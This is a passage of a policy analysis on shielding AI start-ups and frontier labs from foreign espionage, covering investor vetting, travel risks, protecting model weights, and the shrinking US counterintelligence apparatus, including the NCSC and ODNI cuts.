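The hypothetical start-up has five months of cash left. A foreign fund offers $15 million for a small stake, the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, and access to the code. The fund wants to read the code before it pays, to check what it is buying.

Several features of the offer match the indicators in the NCSC's *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024): a company short of money, an indirect foreign investor and a request for sensitive data before any investment. The NCSC also concedes that some of these are routine legal tactics and that all investors conduct due diligence. The offer is therefore a reason to ask questions, and the start-up might go through them like this:

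- *Who is behind the money?* The fund names its managers but not the limited partner, or outside backer, that supplied most of its capital. The start-up asks for the name, because some limited partners are passive and others gain influence or data. If the fund refuses, the start-up should stop there.
- *Could a government demand what the fund learns?* The answer depends on where the fund, its managers and its backers are based. If a government could, the start-up should assume that anything it shows them may travel further.
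- *What does the fund need to see?* It needs to know that the model works. The start-up can run a demonstration on its own machines and let the fund choose the test questions. It would refuse any investor the training code at this stage, and can say so.
- *What if the fund pulls out?* The NCSC advises withholding intellectual property until the deal is final and the money has arrived. A British engineering company did the opposite with an overseas buyer and handed over technology in return for part of the price. The buyer never completed the deal, and the company was left close to collapse.
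- *Would a contract hold?* A promise of secrecy is worth little if no court in the fund's home country would enforce it.
- *What would the observer hear?* Board papers may describe the next model and the gaps in the company's security. The start-up can offer financial reports instead, or exclude the observer from those discussions.

The start-up must also check whether it has to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. Even a minority investment can fall under CFIUS review if it gives the investor a board observer's seat or access to technical information. When filing is voluntary, the NCSC still suggests considering it for the certainty it brings.

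The start-up could reasonably offer the fund a stake and regular financial reports in exchange for the money, without sharing its code or accepting an observer. An honest fund might still decline, and the start-up could then run out of cash. Following the NCSC's advice carries that risk, and the NCSC has no remedy for it. But a start-up that hands over its code to survive may have nothing left to sell.

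### Travel, foreign markets and export controls

In one of the NCSC's travel scenarios, an employee leaves a work laptop in a hotel room during a conference, and someone copies sensitive files to an external drive. In another, a friendly conference delegate keeps in touch, offers paid trips and eventually recruits an employee, who steals documents for three years. British agencies wrote both scenarios as composites, so they illustrate methods but don't show how common those methods are. The remedy for the first is a spare laptop with almost nothing on it, which costs a few hundred dollars and is less convenient than the usual one. For the second, the NCSC recommends talking with travelers before and after a trip, so the company needs to know about trips in advance.

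Opening a foreign office is a larger step, because its staff come under local law. The NCSC cites the case of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who recruited Chinese employees at a French aerospace company's plant in China. He had one of them put malware on a visiting French manager's laptop to get into the company's network in France. Xu later received a 20-year sentence in the United States.

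Export controls can require a license for passing on technical knowledge, even if no goods cross a border. The exporter is responsible for checking whether it needs one, so the start-up should do this before its sales staff promise a foreign customer anything. Patents and similar rights usually apply only in the country or region that grants them, and the NCSC advises registering them before entering a market.

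### When something goes wrong

NPSA advises companies to assume they will be breached. The NCSC's short incident plan covers whom to contact, who decides what, when to escalate and how to keep a record. The invented start-up's board should decide in advance who may cut off the servers at 1 a.m. on a Sunday, and name a deputy for that person. This decision is hard because cutting off the servers might save the weights but would also cut off every customer, perhaps over a false alarm.

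The start-up needs backups that attackers cannot reach so that it can recover from ransomware, but every backup of the model weights is another copy to steal. It should therefore keep few copies of the weights, encrypt them and guard them as closely as the original. It should also rehearse its incident response plan, because an untested plan may list contacts who have left the company.

### How a board or investor can tell

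The NCSC gives investors questions to ask a company. Most are yes-or-no questions, and a founder could honestly answer yes to all of them even if the company's protective measures were minimal. The questions below are the NCSC's, slightly shortened. The evidence is what a skeptical director might ask to see.

| Question | Evidence worth seeing | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is security discussed and owned at board level? | Minutes of a decision that security changed | It comes up once a year |
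| Has the company identified its most valuable assets? | A one-page list, with the number of copies of the weights | Nobody knows how many copies exist |
| Are measures centered on those assets? | The names of everyone who can copy the weights | All 40 staff |
| Has it limited what it shares with partners? | A record of what each partner received | The same data folder for everyone |
| Has it checked its suppliers? | A file that reaches the final owner | A questionnaire the supplier filled in |
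| Has it tested an incident plan? | The date of the last exercise and what went wrong | Nothing went wrong |
| Does it investigate unexpected behavior? | A recent alert and what someone did about it | No alerts at all |

An investor can also ask the company to test its security. The security lead creates a 140-gigabyte file of random numbers, and someone tries to send it outside the company on a Friday evening. The time until anybody calls about the transfer is better evidence of the company's security than a written policy.

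### What a frontier lab would still need

Neither the British nor the American edition mentions model weights. The Secure Innovation documents on the NCSC's *Resources* page all date from October 2024, and no title in its wider list of guidance concerns AI. Much of the advice still applies to AI companies, as the invented start-up shows, but a frontier lab has to look elsewhere for a standard.

The best-known framework for protecting model weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), which defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand standard operations by the most capable state services, and level 5 their top-priority operations. The report's recommendations include keeping the weights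 on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them.

The NCSC is most concerned about foreign states, which RAND's scale addresses chiefly at levels 4 and 5, but the measures Secure Innovation recommends, carried out well, would probably bring a company only to level 2 and part of the way to level 3. That may be enough for a start-up that no foreign intelligence service has made a priority, but it is too little for a lab whose next model several governments want.

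Some labs have since gone further. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections for the weights of its most capable model, including limits on outgoing network traffic and a rule that two people must approve access. It did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated attackers. The European Union published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that July. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to stating which attackers they mean to stop, including insiders.

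The NCSC's "level you find acceptable" is also a poor standard for a frontier lab. A start-up that loses its model bears most of the damage itself, but if a foreign state steals a frontier model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. A risk that the lab's board finds acceptable may therefore still be too high for everyone else.

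## Getting help from government and judging whether it is enough

Secure Innovation tells companies to stay in touch with government, and a frontier lab needs that contact. A private company usually cannot find out alone which foreign intelligence service is targeting it, or whether the investor it met last month has also approached five of its competitors. Government agencies sometimes know, and several offer help to AI companies as of late 2026. But the NCSC can do little in an actual case, and its parent office has lost many of its staff.

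### Whom to call

A company that suspects spying or theft should call the FBI first, because the FBI can investigate, search and arrest. Timing can matter a great deal. In Linwei Ding's case, agents searched his home the day before his flight to Beijing. The other contacts are mostly useful before anything goes wrong or after the FBI has a case.

| Contact | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
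| FBI field office | Investigation of suspected spying or theft | May be unable to tell the company what it finds |
| NCSC | Guidance, bulletins and public warnings | Does not investigate |
| National Security Agency (NSA), through its AI Security Center | Partnerships to protect advanced AI | Aimed at the most advanced technology |
| Military investigators | Help in guarding against foreign spies | Some executives find it one-sided |
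| Justice Department's AI task force | Coordination of criminal and civil cases involving AI | Acts mainly once someone has broken the law |

The partnerships could be the most valuable of these. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop them with "willing" companies (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The help may include threat intelligence, joint exercises to find weaknesses in AI systems, staff vetting, security research that companies cannot do alone, better protection for data centers, and the kind of technical support that defense suppliers get.

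That is much more than the NCSC offers, but no company has a legal right to it, and it depends on funding from Congress. The 120-day period ended on 3 October. Trump did not name the FBI among the agencies that were to build the partnerships, so a lab that joins one would still need its own contact at the FBI. A start-up with 40 staff is unlikely to count as having the country's "most cutting-edge" AI, and would probably have to rely on published guidance and the nearest field office.

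### What companies say they get

Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives say the assistance is often one-sided, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*. Both could be right, because investigators learn from a company's report, but what they could share in return may be classified or part of an open case. The company then cannot tell whether its report was useful, and its staff have less reason to make another.

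Reaching an investigator can also be hard. In Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers*, a former senior official described an acquaintance who tried to contact the FBI about a counterintelligence investigation and heard that "the entire office is out patrolling the streets of Washington, D.C." This secondhand story from an unnamed source does not show how often such calls fail. A company can protect itself by getting to know a specific agent and a deputy before it needs them.

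The large AI companies already do much of this work themselves. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarizes a December 2026 New York Times report on their efforts. The Times drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. In one case, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym, claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team and later learned that she was most likely a spy.

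A member of that team estimated that suspected approaches of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. One employee's estimate is weak evidence of an industry-wide trend, but the companies are clearly worried. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all given staff new advice this year, including specific warnings such as not to drink alone in hotel bars. Some companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad, but this would invite a discrimination claim and wouldn't protect against spies who approach people at home.

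### What has happened to the NCSC

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan to cut ODNI by nearly half. The next month, current and former officials told Defense One that the NCSC would shrink as well. One said a reorganization had already reduced the NCSC's senior leadership from six people to a single acting director.

That last detail soon went out of date. On 18 September 2025, ODNI announced that George W. Street had become director after Senate confirmation (*DNI Gabbard Welcomes George W. Street*, 2025). He still held the post in late November 2026, according to ODNI's *Leadership* page, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center also lists a deputy director and an executive director. But it is hard to tell from these three posts how many people work under them.

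More cuts followed in the summer of 2026 under Bill Pulte, who ran ODNI as acting director for about six weeks. The first round was small, with six staff fired and 45 sent back to their home agencies (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). A former intelligence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some insiders had heard later rounds might also stay small, to avoid trouble with Congress. Pulte announced the fourth round on 26 July and the fifth two days later. Together the five rounds removed roughly 30 percent of ODNI's staff, according to GovConWire's *Jay Clayton Confirmed as Director of National Intelligence*. Pulte did not say who lost their jobs in the fifth round, according to Defense One's *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* (2026). ODNI does not appear to have published a current staff figure for the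 NCSC.

The government defends the cuts by arguing that ODNI has become another layer of the bureaucracy it was supposed to coordinate. MeriTalk reported that Pulte said he was refocusing the office on "national security, the law, and the statute". Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that ODNI had far outgrown its original mandate and should send many borrowed officers back to their home agencies. In 2025 he proposed capping its full-time staff at 650. Jay Clayton, who succeeded Pulte in August, compared the ideal ODNI to a corporate board, which settles disputes and sets priorities but leaves daily operations to others.

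The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, agreed that there was room for responsible reductions but objected to large cuts by an acting official with no national security experience. The former officials who spoke to Defense One in 2025 complained more broadly that the government was weakening its coordination while foreign threats grew. They said some foreign partners, including Five Eyes members, had pulled back from sharing information, often because they no longer knew whom to call. One former official said China routinely tries out cyber strategies in places like Australia and New Zealand before using them against the United States, so American companies may lose some early warnings if those partners are sharing less.

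For AI companies, the government's argument is stronger on operations than on outreach. The NCSC never ran investigations, so an officer who returns from ODNI to the FBI may be more useful to a company there. But warning companies and coordinating the agencies that deal with them is the sort of work Clayton wants ODNI to keep. He also told senators that national and economic security are "synonymous". ODNI now has an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates support for the government's work on investment security, though its official description does not mention advising companies.

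Members of Congress have proposed more drastic changes. A Senate proposal would have moved the NCSC into the FBI, and a House proposal would have created a new National Counterintelligence Center. Moving the NCSC would put advice and investigations in one agency, so a founder worried about an investor would have one place to call. But the NCSC helps coordinate the counterintelligence budgets of the Pentagon, the CIA and the FBI, and the Pentagon and the CIA might not trust an office inside the FBI to do this fairly. A new center could remain independent of all three, but would need time to build relationships with companies. Neither change had taken effect by late November 2026, when Street was still among ODNI's officials. Defense One's sources said that closing the NCSC outright would take an act of Congress, but that cuts could still reduce it to a shell.

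The NCSC has kept publishing despite the cuts. ODNI lists three Safeguarding Our Future bulletins for 2025 and one for 2026. The NCSC's old website, which featured Secure Innovation, is now an archive with a notice that some links may not work. A founder who finds the guidance there can still use the advice but should check the contact details.

### The disbanded strike force

In early 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to prosecute technology theft. It had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people cited by the Times. A White House official responded that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology, but did not say what had replaced the strike force.

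On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a new task force on AI. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), it will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Its stated purpose is to guard against misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others. Stealing a model is a different crime from misusing one, and prosecutors who specialize in AI-assisted fraud may know little about tracing copied chip designs. The new task force could take on theft cases, but it is not an obvious replacement for the old one.

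### Voluntary advice or a security agreement

The NCSC itself gives voluntary advice. When ODNI launched the American edition of Secure Innovation, it promised "cost-effective recommendations you can adopt from day one" and told start-ups that good security would make them more attractive to investors and customers. Voluntary advice suits small firms, because a company with five months of cash cannot pay for an inspection but can limit access to its code at little cost. It works less well for a frontier lab that has to keep out a foreign state.

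Former officials pressed the government to do more at the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies and that the United States had to "rethink counterintelligence". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spying after 2001. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought AI could help detect human spies. Reporting on the hearing, DiMolfetta noted that recent executive orders had given the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific duties to protect quantum research, but that AI had no equivalent counterintelligence framework.

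David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, gave the same committee the fullest proposal. His *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* calls for a lasting "security compact" between the government and the frontier labs. The government would provide classified threat intelligence, help with investigations and vetting, and rapid coordination when something goes wrong. In return, the labs would meet "serious standards" for privileged access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response.

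For start-ups, Feith proposes what he calls a "counterintelligence threshold". A company crosses it when its technology becomes important enough for a foreign intelligence service to want, which can happen within months if a prototype suddenly works. He argues that Washington has no systematic way to notice. Officials often learn of such a company only when it wins a defense contract, happens to meet the right person in government, or suffers a break-in. Once a company crossed the threshold, the government would offer it these kinds of help:

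- better threat intelligence and a designated counterintelligence contact
- voluntary security assessments
- assistance with cybersecurity and advice on insiders
- help with foreign investment and partnerships

Stronger obligations would come later, and only for companies that receive classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access.

The idea addresses a gap in Secure Innovation, which gives much the same advice to an obscure company and to one that several governments want to steal from. But Feith does not say how officials would measure the threshold. Computing power or scores on standard tests might work for AI, but a start-up with a new training method could be worth stealing from before it had trained a large model. A government list of companies that had crossed the threshold could also help spies choose targets.

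Government help with vetting could also cause problems. An engineer who loses a job because of classified information may never learn what it was or get a chance to correct it. If the information were only that the engineer had relatives in China, the government would be treating ancestry as grounds for suspicion, which John C. Yang criticized. A fair vetting program would need some form of appeal, which Feith does not describe.

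### Binding rules and the cost of secrecy

Feith does not say what should happen to a lab that refuses his compact. The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The main argument for compulsion is that a lab that spends heavily on security, or slows its researchers down, can lose ground to one that does not, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. But "adequate" is vague, and someone has to judge whether a lab's protection would stop a foreign state. Binding standards in the United States would need an enforcer other than the NCSC, which would have to compete with the labs for skilled staff.

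Others worry that tighter security could harm research. In its 2019 report *Fundamental Research Security*, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, warned against new restrictions on basic research at universities, stressed the value of foreign scientists, and recommended treating undisclosed foreign ties as a matter of research integrity. Feith partly agrees. He told the committee that staff who travel, publish and change jobs help drive American innovation, even though they also give spies more openings.

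How much the two sides disagree depends on what a lab restricts. Restricting who can copy model weights does little harm to open research, since few outside scientists had access to them. Restrictions on publishing methods, attending conferences or hiring foreign researchers would do much more damage, and could drive away the people a lab most needs. A binding standard for weights and the systems that hold them is therefore easier to defend than a general rule of secrecy.

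### How little anyone has measured

No official evaluation of whether Secure Innovation has prevented thefts appears to be public. The best available figure on uptake is the British one from 2024, when more than 500 companies had used the online planning tool. The NCSC does not seem to have published a comparable count of American companies that have read or followed its guidance.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the NCSC in 2022 and concluded that it lacked a clear mission and enough authority and resources. That supports the view that the NCSC needed reform before the recent cuts. But the review mainly examined how the government organizes counterintelligence and did not measure how much outreach had improved companies' security.

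Defense contractors with security clearances have better data because they must report suspicious contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees them, identified roughly 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Suspicious-contact reports fell over the same period from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. If the incidents all came from those reports, about one report in eight revealed a real attempt, up from one in twelve. Contractors may have become better at recognizing what matters, or they may have stopped reporting doubtful cases, some of which were real.

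AI companies without clearances have no such duty, so nobody can make even this rough calculation for them. The NCSC could help without new powers to inspect. Congress has already told it to develop standards for surveys of how vulnerable the private sector is to foreign intelligence. A survey of AI companies could cover how many people can copy the weights, when the company last tested its alerts, and whether it heard back after its last report to the government. Repeating the survey every two years would show whether companies were protecting themselves better.
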